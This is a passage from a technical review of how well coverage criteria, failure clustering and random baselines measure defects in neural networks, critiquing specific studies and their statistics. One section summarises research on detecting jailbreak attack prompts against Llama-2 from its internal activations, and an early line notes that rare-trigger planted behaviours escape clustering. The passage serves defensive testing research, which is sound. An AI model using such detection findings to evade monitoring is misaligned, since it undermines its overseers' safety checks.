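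With a fixed list of clusters, suite B could score five if each cause had produced enough similar failures elsewhere. A cause that has produced only one or two failures would still be missed. Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept that their method therefore underestimates the number of defects, and consider this tolerable because testers care more about defects that cause frequent failures. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but less so for a planted behaviour with a rare trigger.

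### Whether a cluster is a defect

The main evidence that clusters correspond to defects comes from retraining. Aghababaeyan and colleagues took one cluster at a time, added 85% of its images to the original training set and retrained the model. They tested it on the remaining 15% of the cluster and on all the other clusters. If each cluster has its own cause, retraining on most of its images should fix the failures on the rest and help much less with the other clusters.

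They did this for the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 classifiers and repeated each test five times. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on three randomly chosen clusters for each of their four datasets. Accuracy on every cluster was zero before retraining because the clusters contain only failures.

| Data | Clusters tried | Accuracy on the rest of the cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
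|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 10 | 67% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 10 | 69% | 30% |
| Digits | 3 | 67% | 21% |
| Steering angles | 3 | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps | 3 | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews | 3 | 79% | 16% |

The gap is large in every row, so the clusters are not arbitrary mixtures of failures. If they were, retraining on one should help the others just as much. A developer who labels part of a cluster can therefore expect retraining to fix much of the rest.

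Zhang and colleagues conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault. The experiment doesn't show this, because a network that learns from some images usually improves on similar ones, whatever caused the original mistakes.

Suppose the building classifier labels castles as palaces when the sky is clear, whether they are grey stone or red brick. The same defect causes both errors, but the images look different enough to form two clusters. Retraining on the grey castles may lead the network to classify grey stone buildings under a clear sky as castles, while it still classifies red brick buildings by the sky. Accuracy would then rise sharply on the remaining grey castles but only a little on the red ones, which, by the experiment's logic, would mean there are two defects.

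The opposite mistake, counting two defects as one, is also possible. A cluster of similar photographs might contain some that fail because of the sky and others that fail because nearby training images have the wrong labels. Retraining on 85% of the cluster, with correct labels, could fix both kinds of failure, so they would appear to come from the same defect.

A stricter test would split a cluster into two halves that look as different as possible and retrain on one half. If all the failures share a cause that retraining removes, the other half should improve almost as much as held-out images from the first half. If the improvement shrinks as images become less similar to the retraining images, similarity probably explains the original result.

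The accuracy on other clusters is also hard to interpret because neither study describes a control in which the model is retrained on the original data alone. That retraining would correct some of the old failures by chance. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that fixing one fault may partly fix related ones. This could well be true, but an unknown share of the 16% to 32% may come from retraining itself.

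The experiments covered only the ten largest clusters for each CIFAR-10 classifier, about 5% of the 187 clusters for one and 6% of the 177 for the other. Aghababaeyan and colleagues chose large clusters because small ones don't leave enough images to test. The 12-layer network had 2,880 failures in its training and test sets, or about 15 per cluster, so the 15% set aside for testing would be about two images. Most of the clusters counted as defects therefore haven't been checked even indirectly.

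The heat maps add little independent evidence. They show that images in the same cluster have similar features, but the algorithm grouped the images by that similarity.

If the number of failure clusters merely reflected how varied a suite was, it should rise with the number of clusters the suite covers in the whole test set, where the model gets most images right. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared the two numbers for 60 random suites at each of four sizes, on two models. None of the eight correlations was both positive and statistically significant. The number of failure clusters therefore seems to measure something other than general variety, although random suites of the same size may not differ enough in variety for a strong relationship to appear.

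Aghababaeyan and colleagues say that their validation is indirect, because nobody can check the estimate against the true number of faults. Later papers are less cautious. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, describing the same heat maps, say that the inputs in each cluster share a root cause that is distinct from those of other clusters. They acknowledge possible approximation errors and defend the method by its wide use in earlier studies. That wide use makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't make the clusters more accurate.

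### Concepts as a way to describe failures

People usually describe the cause of a failure in words, such as "sunlit castles", rather than as a region in a space of 512 numbers. CAFD, the selection method by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, brings such descriptions into testing. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find the ten concepts that best fit each image. For every concept, it then calculates a concept failure ratio:

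CFR = (training images with the concept that the model gets wrong) / (all training images with the concept).

If 400 training photographs show scaffolding and the model gets 60 wrong, the ratio for scaffolding is 0.15. CAFD combines the ratios for an image's ten concepts with the model's outputs, the image's DeepGini score and a measure of whether similar training images support the model's answer. A simple statistical model then estimates how likely the image is to fail.

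On ImageNet, the 500 images CAFD chose covered about 405 clusters, about 7% more than the 380 or so covered by DeepGini's 500. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report a 21% improvement because they measure how much of DeepGini's remaining gap to a perfect score CAFD closed.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use the concepts to help choose the tests, but they count defects using the clusters from VGG-16 features. Their results therefore depend on the same assumption that each cluster has its own cause. For the ImageNet classifier, they count 5,801 clusters. When 500 images reach 405 of them, between 405 and 500 images must have failed, so the failure count is close to the cluster count.

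For the film-review model, by contrast, DSA's 123 failing inputs formed only two clusters. These might be two broad defects, or they might just separate positive reviews misclassified as negative from negative reviews misclassified as positive. A supposed defect covers about 60 of the suite's failing inputs in this study, but barely more than one in the other. Some of this difference may be real, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the film reviews have two, but the features and clustering settings also differ. The answer to whether many failures mean many defects therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divide the failures.

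A tester could instead group failures directly by the concepts in each image. The groups would have names, so a tester who suspected that sunlit castles caused failures could collect more photographs of them to check. But a photograph of a sunlit castle also shows a tower, grass and perhaps tourists. With ten concepts per image, the same failure could belong to ten groups, and the number of groups would depend on how the tester chose among them. Some causes, such as stopping training too early, may not correspond to any visible concept.

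The concept failure ratio has another weakness when the defect is a gap in the training data. In the building classifier's training set, clear skies appear only above palaces, and the network labels those photographs correctly. The ratio for "clear sky" is therefore zero, even though a clear sky makes the network fail on castles. CAFD's other features might still flag a castle under a clear sky, but the sky would count as evidence that the network would label the image correctly.

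## Does coverage track defects when suite size is fixed?

Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and expose more defects, so if a researcher pools small suites with large ones, the two numbers will be correlated even if coverage carries no information about defects. In this invented example, six suites test the same model, which has ten known defects:

| Suite | Inputs | Coverage | Defects exposed |
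|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40% | 3 |
| B | 50 | 42% | 2 |
| C | 50 | 44% | 3 |
| D | 500 | 70% | 8 |
| E | 500 | 72% | 9 |
| F | 500 | 74% | 8 |

Across all six suites, the correlation between coverage and defects is 0.98, but it is exactly zero among the suites with 50 inputs and among those with 500. A tester who can label 500 inputs and picks suite F for its high coverage will find one fewer defect than with suite E.

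Early experiments on neural networks did not hold suite size fixed. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that researchers would measure the coverage of a test set, add an equal number of adversarial examples, and treat the increase as evidence that coverage responds to them. But adding any images might have the same effect, so Chen, Yan and colleagues compared the two kinds of addition, using k-multisection coverage on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Coverage was 58.53% with 5,000 test images. It rose to 63.83% when they added 5,000 adversarial examples, and to 64.50% when they added 5,000 more ordinary test images instead.

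### How to control for size

Researchers found this problem earlier in ordinary software. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five Java programs and scored each suite by how many mutants it killed. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and this score was low to moderate. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues cite this result as a lack of correlation, which somewhat overstates it.

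*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, presented at the software engineering conference ASE in 2020, argues against holding suite size fixed. It argues that size is a consequence of the coverage target rather than a confounder, because a tester who aims for 90% coverage keeps adding tests until the suite reaches it. Fixing the size therefore removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. It also means comparing suites that nobody would build, such as 500 tests drawn at random just to meet a fixed size. The paper proposes accounting for size without sorting suites into size groups.

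Random suites of the same size usually have similar coverage, and this narrow range tends to weaken any correlation between coverage and defects found. A weak correlation among such suites is therefore only weak evidence against coverage as a measure of defect finding. Experiments that vary coverage widely while keeping suite size fixed are more informative.

The right comparison depends on the tester's decision. A tester deciding whether to keep testing can compare suites of different sizes, but should still check that a coverage target does better than the same number of random tests. If the choice is between two suites that cost the same to label, the tester needs to know what coverage adds when size is fixed. The fixed-size question matters more here because labels are expensive.

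A strong correlation may not help with choosing a tool, either. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman ran ten fuzzers on 24 ordinary programs for 23 hours. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found, but the two measures did not agree well on which fuzzer was best. This could happen if three good fuzzers reached 61%, 62% and 63% coverage and found 9, 11 and 8 bugs, while three poor ones reached about 20% and found one or two. The correlation would be high because coverage separates the good fuzzers from the poor ones, but the fuzzer with the most coverage would have found the fewest bugs of the good three.

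### Image suites of equal size

Harel-Canada and colleagues avoided the problem of similar coverage by deliberately increasing coverage. They started each suite with 100 images, spread evenly over the classes, and altered the images with an adversarial method. The method's usual goal is to make the network fail, and they added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly over a layer's neurons. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 suites for eight networks that classified digits, classified small photographs or predicted steering angles. For one digit classifier, coverage at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 15% to as much as 41%.

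They then compared neuron coverage with defect detection, their term for the share of the 100 images that the network gets wrong. Eight networks, two adversarial methods and four coverage thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two were strong and positive, and both came from the same digit classifier. Another 33 were negative, and eight had no value.

Harel-Canada and colleagues' results suggest no consistent relationship between neuron coverage and the number of defects detected, although the researchers conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. Averaged over the networks, the correlations lie between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of method and threshold. For one CIFAR-10 network, five of the eight correlations are between 0.52 and 0.59. The added term also competes with the search for wrong answers, so some of the negative correlations may reflect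 how the researchers made the images rather than coverage itself.

The study also measured variety by how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. If coverage led to more varied behaviour, suites with higher coverage should produce more evenly spread predictions. Only three of the 64 correlations between coverage and evenness were strong and positive, and 21 were negative.

Chen and colleagues examined more coverage criteria and more kinds of data, using nine pairs of model and dataset that included ImageNet classifiers, steering networks and a speech recogniser. For each pair, they built suites of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs by mixing ordinary test inputs with adversarial ones in random proportions. They made 500 suites for each combination of size and adversarial method. They then used a rank correlation to test whether suites with more adversarial inputs had higher coverage.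 This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The table shows how many correlations were moderate or strong for suites of 1,000 inputs. Each criterion has 29 correlations, except distance-based surprise coverage, which has 25 because it doesn't apply to steering networks.

| Criterion | Above 0.4 | Below −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 | 2 |
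| Top-k | 2 | 8 |
| k-multisection | 1 | 7 |
| Boundary | 3 | 1 |
| Strong activation | 5 | 1 |
| Surprise, likelihood-based | 13 | 0 |
| Surprise, distance-based | 5 | 4 |

The five criteria that count neurons or sections of their range tracked defects poorly. Of their 145 correlations, 11 were above 0.4 and 19 were below −0.4. On one steering network, top-k and k-multisection coverage had correlations of −0.98 or −0.99 for both kinds of altered image, so they ranked the suites almost exactly backwards. Results were similar for suites of 100 and 500 inputs. Chen and colleagues also report that these criteria generally fail to track the share of failing inputs, whether or not the inputs are adversarial.

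However, this experiment is a hard test for a criterion that rewards variety. Suppose a criterion lists 100 items, of which ordinary images can cover 60 and adversarial images can also cover 60, with 40 items in common. A large suite of only ordinary images covers about 60 items, as does one of only adversarial images, but an even mixture covers about 80. Coverage then rises and then falls as the share of adversarial images grows, so the rank correlation is close to zero. Judged by that correlation, the criterion would fail, even though it correctly gave the most varied suite the highest coverage.

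Aghababaeyan and colleagues used an outcome closer to distinct defects, the number of failure clusters each suite reached. They drew random suites of equal size from ordinary images and found that coverage rarely correlated significantly with this number. A score of how varied the images' features are, which ignores the tested network's neurons, did better than the coverage criteria. That comparison may favour the score somewhat, because the score and the clusters both use features from the VGG-16 network. Random suites of ordinary images also tend to have similar coverage, so the scarcity of significant correlations is weaker evidence against coverage than it first appears.

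### Studies that compare or retrain models

Researchers often cite two other studies against coverage, but neither ranks test suites by the defects they expose.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 models to classify digits and small photographs. They attacked each model with three adversarial methods and retrained it on the results of each attack, for a total of 100 models. They calculated 25 measures, including eight of coverage and two of robustness, which is how much an input must change before the model's answer changes. Neuron coverage correlated weakly and negatively with one robustness measure (between −0.16 and −0.29) and had no significant correlation with the other.

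All the models for a given dataset ran on the same test set. A correlation across them shows whether models in which the test set activates more neurons are more robust, which depends heavily on how the models are built. It doesn't show which of two suites finds one model's defects better. Similarly, if a suite covers 90% of one ordinary program and 60% of another, the difference doesn't show whether a second suite would find more bugs in either.

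Dong and colleagues also checked whether adversarial examples that added more coverage led to a larger gain in robustness after retraining. Almost none of the correlations were significant, and the exceptions were negative. But the number of examples varied because the researchers kept only those that fooled the model, and the average success rate of an attack on a family of models ranged from 25% to 94%. More importantly, retraining is a different goal from finding defects.

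Yan and colleagues also used retraining in their 2020 study. They generated altered images with the coverage-guided tool DeepHunter and kept those that the network got wrong and that raised coverage. They added these images to the training data in stages and retrained the network at each stage. The network's quality did not improve steadily as coverage increased. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* repeated the experiment with a larger network and an additional dataset of satellite images, and got the same result.

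The replication also retrained networks on either failing images that raised coverage or failing images that didn't. If coverage identifies the more valuable failures, the first group of networks should have ended up better. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). This tests coverage more directly than the original experiment because both sets of images consist of failures. However, the paper doesn't describe holding the number of images equal, and with p-values as low as 0.079, a larger experiment might detect a modest benefit.

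Both studies also found that adversarial methods that follow the network's gradients caused more wrong answers than DeepHunter did. In the replication, the difference was significant at p < 0.001. The gradient methods therefore have much higher triggered-fault counts, but they seem to find different kinds of failures. Retraining on the inputs from one approach didn't repair the failures found by the other. Retraining on gradient-based examples still didn't repair DeepHunter's failures when the replication limited DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, such as noise and brightness, so its rotations and blurring can't fully explain that result.

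A developer who used only the method that triggered more failures would therefore have missed some problems. This favours DeepHunter, but not necessarily coverage. Crediting coverage would require showing that the same image changes find fewer of these problems without coverage guidance.

### Results that favour coverage

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, likelihood-based surprise coverage, which scores how improbable a test's activations are, tracked the share of adversarial inputs much better than the criteria that count neurons. Its correlations with that share were moderate or stronger for five of the nine models. They were at least 0.91 for the digit classifier and reached 0.99 for both steering networks.

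It did much worse on harder image tasks. For the two ImageNet classifiers, none of its correlations exceeded 0.19, and for the classifier with 100 classes they were all negative. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the score depends on the class the model predicts, and less accurate models often predict the wrong one.

The criterion is also very sensitive to the upper bound that the tester sets on the score. The bound is supposed to exclude inputs that have nothing to do with the task, such as a picture of an apple for a network that reads traffic signs. Chen and colleagues first set it to the highest score of any test input, so that it excluded nothing. When they lowered it to leave out the top 10% of scores, the correlations changed completely:

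| Model | Highest score as bound | Top 10% excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.91 to 0.92 | −0.23 to 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.54 to 0.71 | −0.86 to −0.83 |

This is probably because many adversarial inputs have very high scores. Under the lower bound, these inputs fall outside every bucket, so a suite with more of them has fewer inputs that can add coverage. Nobody has published a rule for choosing the bound, and a tester who chose the lower one would have reached the opposite conclusion about which suites were best.

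There is weaker evidence that strong activation coverage, which counts neurons whose activation exceeds its training range, tracks defects. It did best of the five neuron-based criteria, and two of its four correlations on steering networks were above 0.5, but another, on images with altered lighting, was −0.65.

Xie and colleagues proposed measuring coverage of the pathways in the network that contributed most to a decision, partly because studies had found so little connection between the older criteria and failures. They report that their criterion responds to errors on both ordinary and adversarial inputs. This is some evidence that a criterion closer to the network's reasoning can do better. However, it still responds to wrong answers, so it predicts the failure rate rather than the number of distinct defects.

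### Coverage in language models

Measuring coverage is harder in large language models because of their size. For *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Li and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store a model's internal activity on 8,000 prompts. They had to leave out boundary and k-multisection coverage because finding each neuron's normal range would have meant running the model on all its training data.

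The main experiment compared ordinary prompts with attack prompts, which are written to get a model to answer requests it has been trained to refuse. It began with Llama-2-7b-chat, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and 200 prompts of each of four kinds: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and attack prompts. The prompts were then grouped by the model's internal activity at several depths.

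In the early layers, refused requests and attack prompts fell into the same group. By the last layer, these two had separated, and ordinary questions formed a third group. The paraphrases stayed with the ordinary questions throughout, so the grouping didn't just reflect wording. Zhou and colleagues also found significant differences in coverage between ordinary and attack prompts. A classifier that used the model's internal activity to tell the two apart averaged 93.61% accuracy.

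In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether coverage responds to errors. They used older language models of three designs, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. For each classification task, they started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set, one with small changes that left the model's answer unchanged and one with similar changes that made it wrong. The two altered sets were the same size, so if coverage tracks errors, adding the set with wrong answers should raise coverage noticeably more.

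It raised coverage only slightly more. These are the average gains, in percentage points, for models like Llama-2 that generate text one word at a time:

| Criterion | Adding texts with unchanged answers | Adding texts with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 |
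| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The differences were even smaller for the other two designs. The paper's main figure for the average advantage of wrong answers is 0.32%, but it gives 0.28% elsewhere, and its detailed results average about 0.23 percentage points. All three are much smaller than the gains of around 20 points in boundary coverage, which came almost entirely from altering the texts. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage probably responds to errors, but too weakly to help a tester choose between suites.

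Causality-aware coverage, which counts connections where one neuron measurably affects another, may deserve a closer look. In this group of models, its gain was several times larger for wrong answers than for unchanged ones, but the gains were very small and the ratio was much lower for the other designs. NLC, the covariance-based criterion that did best in the image experiments by Yuan and colleagues, fell whenever the researchers added texts with wrong answers.

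Coverage was much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with 5,000 slightly altered copies of a small sample. On Llama-2, boundary coverage was 45.0% for the originals and 26.3% for the copies. They also included a larger set of copies, which they assumed should rank between the two. Coverage ranked the three sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks, and NLC and its variant accounted for three of the seven exceptions. Kim and colleagues dispute the ranking assumed in the image version of this experiment.

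Coverage was also higher when a suite included more categories. For BERT, neuron coverage at the highest threshold was 67.5% for 5,000 texts from one category and 83.0% for 2,500 texts from each of two categories. Coverage could therefore help a tester with unlabelled texts avoid near-copies or missing categories. The experiment didn't test whether the more varied suite also exposes more defects.

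Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the generation of new tests. They started from 1,000 texts and made 10,000 altered versions, keeping those that raised coverage for further changes. The table shows how many made the model fail:

| Guidance | Failing inputs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
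| All three | 2,045 |

The 15 extra failures with neuron coverage could easily be due to chance. Using all three criteria gave 29% more failures than no guidance, which is a real improvement if it holds up in other runs. But the comparison fixed the number of texts, not the computing time, and measuring coverage takes time that an unguided run could spend on more tests. The guided runs could also alter a text more than once, which may have helped them cause failures regardless of coverage. As in the image experiments, nobody checked whether the extra failures came from additional defects.

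### Unusual inputs and defects

The classifier built by Zhou and colleagues shows that attack prompts leave a recognisable trace inside a model. There are several gaps in the argument that coverage can therefore find defects in language models, because a successful attack prompt is a failure and can be distinguished from an ordinary prompt by its coverage.

An unusual internal state doesn't mean the model has done anything wrong. In the same study, harmful requests that the model should refuse also formed their own group. A criterion that gives higher scores for unusual activity will score a suite of harmful requests that the model correctly refuses above a suite of ordinary questions.

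Defects can also appear on inputs that cause ordinary activity in the model. An image of a sunlit castle may do this in the classifier that relies on the sky, and a measure of unusual activity would then give the image a low score.

Coverage based on a score may not distinguish between test suites, even when the score distinguishes well between individual inputs. For one CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues found that many adversarial images had higher surprise scores than ordinary ones. But the scores were so close together that they fell into only a few buckets, and most of the correlations between surprise coverage and the share of adversarial images in a suite were close to zero.

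The most serious gap is that recognising failures is different from telling their causes apart. Suppose suite X has 100 attack prompts that all exploit one weakness, and suite Y has 20 prompts for each of five weaknesses. A classifier could identify every prompt in both suites as an attack. For coverage to be a guide to defects, it would have to be higher for Y than for X, although both suites have the same size and the same number of failures. Neither of the two language-model studies makes this comparison. Among the studies of neural networks described here, only the one by Aghababaeyan and colleagues uses an estimate of distinct defects as its outcome:

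| Study | Outcome measured | Control for size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inozemtseva and Holmes | Mutants killed in ordinary programs | Same number of tests | Low to moderate correlation |
| Böhme and colleagues | Bugs found by fuzzers | Same running time | Very strong correlation, but poor agreement on the best fuzzer |
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | Share of images that fail | 100 images per suite | 2 of 64 correlations strong and positive, 33 negative |
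| Chen and colleagues | Share of adversarial or failing inputs | 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs | Poor for criteria based on neurons, mixed for surprise coverage |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Clusters of failures | Random suites of equal size | Significant correlations rare |
| Dong and colleagues | Robustness of models | Same test set for every model, but no fixed number of examples in retraining | Little or no correlation |
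| Yan and colleagues, and the 2022 replication | Model quality after retraining | None described | No steady improvement as coverage rises |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ordinary or attack prompt | Classifies single prompts | 93.61% average accuracy |
| Ren and colleagues, errors | Coverage gain from wrong answers | Altered sets of equal size | Advantage of about 0.2 to 0.3 points |
| Ren and colleagues, variety | Expected order of suites | Partly, since one set of copies is larger | Expected order in 26 of 33 cases |
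| Ren and colleagues, generation | Failing inputs | 10,000 texts per run | 2,045 with three criteria, 1,589 without guidance |

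## What makes a random baseline fair

When researchers say that a method beats random testing, they may mean any of three procedures. A tester checking the classifier that tells castles from palaces by the sky could pick photographs at random from an existing collection. The tester could instead start from a few photographs and apply random changes, such as blurring or brightening, or collect photographs in the proportions in which users will submit them. Each procedure keeps something different equal between the method and its baseline:

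| Random baseline | What it keeps equal | What a better result then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Selection from a fixed pool | The available inputs and the number of labels | The method picks more useful inputs from that pool |
| Mutation of starting inputs | The starting inputs and the possible changes | Guidance works better than changing inputs blindly |
| Sampling from expected use | How often each kind of input occurs in use | The method finds failures sooner than ordinary use would |

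If a test generator changes images, a fair random baseline has to change them too. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) generates tests by adding fog, rain, blur and similar effects to images that the network classifies correctly. Random selection from those starting images would find no failures, so a generator that caused even one would beat it. That comparison would credit the generator's guidance with any failures that the fog and blur caused.

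### How the pool limits the ratio

Papers often report how many times more failing inputs a method finds than random selection. If a share r of the pool makes the model fail, n random picks contain on average n × r failing inputs. No method can find more than n failing inputs with n picks, so

ratio ≤ n / (n × r) = 1/r.

A method can find at most twice as many failures as random selection when half of the pool fails, but up to 100 times as many when 1% of it fails.

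Zhang and colleagues tested the digit classifier LeNet-5 with suites of 50 to 200 images, averaging 125. On the original test images, which the network classifies correctly 98.68% of the time, DeepGini found 51.25 failing inputs and random selection found 1.0. On a pool in which half of the images were adversarial, DeepGini found 118.25 and random selection found 61.25. With the same network, DeepGini found 51 times as many failing inputs as random selection on the first pool and 1.9 times as many on the second.

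The figure of 51 also depends on how the random runs happened to turn out. With a failure rate of 1.32%, 125 random picks should contain 1.65 failing inputs on average, which would make DeepGini 31 times better. A researcher who knows the pool's failure rate can simply use n × r as the baseline, without running random selection at all:

| Pool | Failure rate | Random, expected | Random, found | DeepGini, found | DeepGini ÷ expected | Ceiling (1/r) |
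|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 1.32% | 1.65 | 1.0 | 51.25 | 31 | 76 |
| Half corrupted | 7.93% | 9.9 | 14.25 | 76.75 | 7.7 | 12.6 |
| Half adversarial | 49.94% | 62.4 | 61.25 | 118.25 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

It is more informative to ask how much of the possible improvement over random selection a method achieves:

(found − expected) / (most possible − expected).

The original set has only 132 failing images, so even a perfect method would average 103.5 over the four suite sizes. DeepGini achieved 49% of the possible improvement on the original digits, 58% on the corrupted pool and 89% on the adversarial pool, where its ratio was lowest.

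The ceiling can also reveal mistakes in published results. Zhang and colleagues list an accuracy of 57.28% for a malware detector on a pool with adversarially altered apps, which gives a ceiling of 2.3. But DSA, the distance-based surprise score, found 124 failing apps there and random selection found 11, a ratio of 11. The listed accuracy therefore can't be right for the pool that the methods drew from, and the random result suggests an accuracy of about 91%. A pool of adversarial film reviews has the same problem, with a ceiling of 1.75 and a ratio of 3.1.

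Random selection is easy to beat at finding failures, so a new method for finding them should also have to beat DeepGini, which needs only the model's outputs. Random selection is hard to beat at estimating accuracy, where its average error was 1.97 percentage points, compared with 73.07 for DSA. Its average error was also lower than those of four methods that other researchers had designed to estimate accuracy.

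An error of about two points is what sampling theory predicts. If a model's true accuracy is a, the standard error of an estimate from n random inputs is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

For an accuracy of 90% and 125 inputs this is 2.7 points, which corresponds to an average error of about 2.1 points.

A random sample from a pool estimates the model's accuracy on that pool, which may differ greatly from its accuracy in use. The LeNet-5 results imply that the network gets about 99% of the adversarial digits wrong. If one image in 100 were adversarial in ordinary use, the network would fail on about 2.3% of images, but even a perfect estimate from the half-adversarial pool would put its failure rate at 50%.

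### Seeds, kinds of change and depth

When tests are generated, the two sides can also differ in their seeds, the inputs a generator starts from. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* describes running two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on nm, a program that lists the symbols in compiled code. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small file with some content. AFL found 23 from the same small file. Unequal seeds favour the side whose seeds are closer to a failure, so both sides should start from the same seeds, and researchers should repeat the comparison with several sets of seeds.

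A guided run and its random baseline may also use the same seeds differently. Vekariya and colleagues found that 78% of seeds led to at least one failing input with their own rule for choosing which seed to change next, compared with 65% with the rule from the tool DeepHunter and 7% with the one from TensorFuzz. If the guided run and the baseline use different rules, some of the difference in results may come from the rule. Both should therefore choose seeds in the same way, unless the researchers want to test the rule itself.

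A tool that can add thick fog to an image will probably cause more failures than one that can only brighten it slightly. The guided method and the random baseline therefore need the same mutation operators (the changes they can make to an input), with the same limits on their strength. Ren and colleagues did this in their text-generation experiment, where the guided and unguided runs both replaced words with synonyms, altered tenses and repeated words.

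However, only the guided runs in that experiment could change a text more than once, so the two sides differed in mutation depth, the number of changes between a seed and the final test. Depth usually favours the guided side because changes add up. The model failed on 15.9% of the texts without guidance and on 20.5% when three coverage criteria guided the run. If texts that didn't make the model fail after one change did so 30% of the time after a second, and about a third of the guided texts had two changes, depth alone would explain the whole difference.

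To equalise depth, the unguided run should also put changed inputs back into the queue as often as the guided run does, but choose them at random.

### Computing time and the number of tests kept

Measuring coverage takes time, so giving guided and random testing the same number of tests favours guided testing. In the experiments by Vekariya and colleagues, an average run took 128 minutes with the fastest criterion, which uses the average internal representation of each class. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and k-multisection coverage took more than two days.

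Giving the unguided run as much time as the guided one could reverse Ren and colleagues' result. Their guided runs on classification tasks took about 97 seconds with neuron coverage and 265 seconds with all three criteria. They give no time for the unguided run, but it had less to compute than either guided run. If the reported times cover complete runs, the unguided run could have produced at least 27,000 texts in 265 seconds, instead of 10,000. At the same failure rate, about 4,300 would have failed, roughly twice the 2,045 from the guided run.

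A comparison with random testing is fairer with equal computing time if software checks the outputs automatically, and with an equal number of tests if people have to label each one, because labels then cost much more than computing.

The length of the run can also determine which method comes out ahead. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reports that after 13 hours on gif2png, an image converter, AFLFast had found nearly 40 crashing inputs and AFL none. After 24 hours the totals were 52 and 39. On nm, with non-empty seeds, AFL was significantly ahead after six hours and behind after 24. Reporting totals throughout a run, rather than only at the end, would show such changes.

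A fair comparison also depends on which tests are counted. A guided run often discards inputs that don't raise coverage, while a random run may keep everything. Dividing failures by the number of tests kept tends to favour the more selective run, whereas a raw count favours the run that keeps more. Suppose a guided run keeps 1,000 images, of which 600 fail, and a random run keeps 5,000, of which 2,000 fail. The guided run has the higher failure rate, 60% against 40%, but the random run has more than three times as many failures.

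Researchers can make the comparison fairer by counting every input that the testing method and the random baseline ran, including those they discarded. To compare suites that people will label, researchers can draw the same number of tests at random from those each approach kept.

### Invalid inputs and wrong labels

A generator can make a network fail by producing an image that no longer shows anything recognisable. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) define an input as valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. An unrealistically coloured dog can therefore be a valid input for an animal classifier, but a photograph of a car is invalid, even though the classifier will still name an animal.

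Riccio and Tonella examined five generators on three classification tasks, using two automatic validators and 220 human assessors. The validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time. Three of the five generators searched for inputs that increase coverage as well as inputs that cause wrong answers, so the overall 84% doesn't show whether aiming for coverage makes invalid inputs more common.

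Invalid inputs may raise coverage under some criteria. Boundary coverage, for instance, counts activations outside the range seen in training, which an unrecognisable image may well produce. Counting failures on invalid inputs also favours whichever method changes its images more. If a guided run produces 1,100 failures, 84% of them on valid inputs, and a random run produces 1,000, 95% of them on valid inputs, the guided run has more failures in total but fewer valid ones (924 against 950).

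Applying the same automatic validator to both sides helps, but a strict validator could favour random testing. The validators in the study use a second network trained to reconstruct images like those in the training set, and reject images it reconstructs poorly. They sometimes reject unusual images that people can recognise, which are among the tests a coverage method is supposed to find. People should check a sample of the accepted and rejected images from each side, without knowing which side produced them.

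Even a valid input can have the wrong label. Generators usually give a changed input the label of its seed, but a handwritten 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. If the network classifies it as a 9, the test oracle records a failure even though the classification is correct. Riccio and Tonella found that generators don't always preserve the label. The same problem occurs in text. Ren and colleagues ruled out swapping words because exchanging "man" and "telescope" in a sentence can change its meaning.

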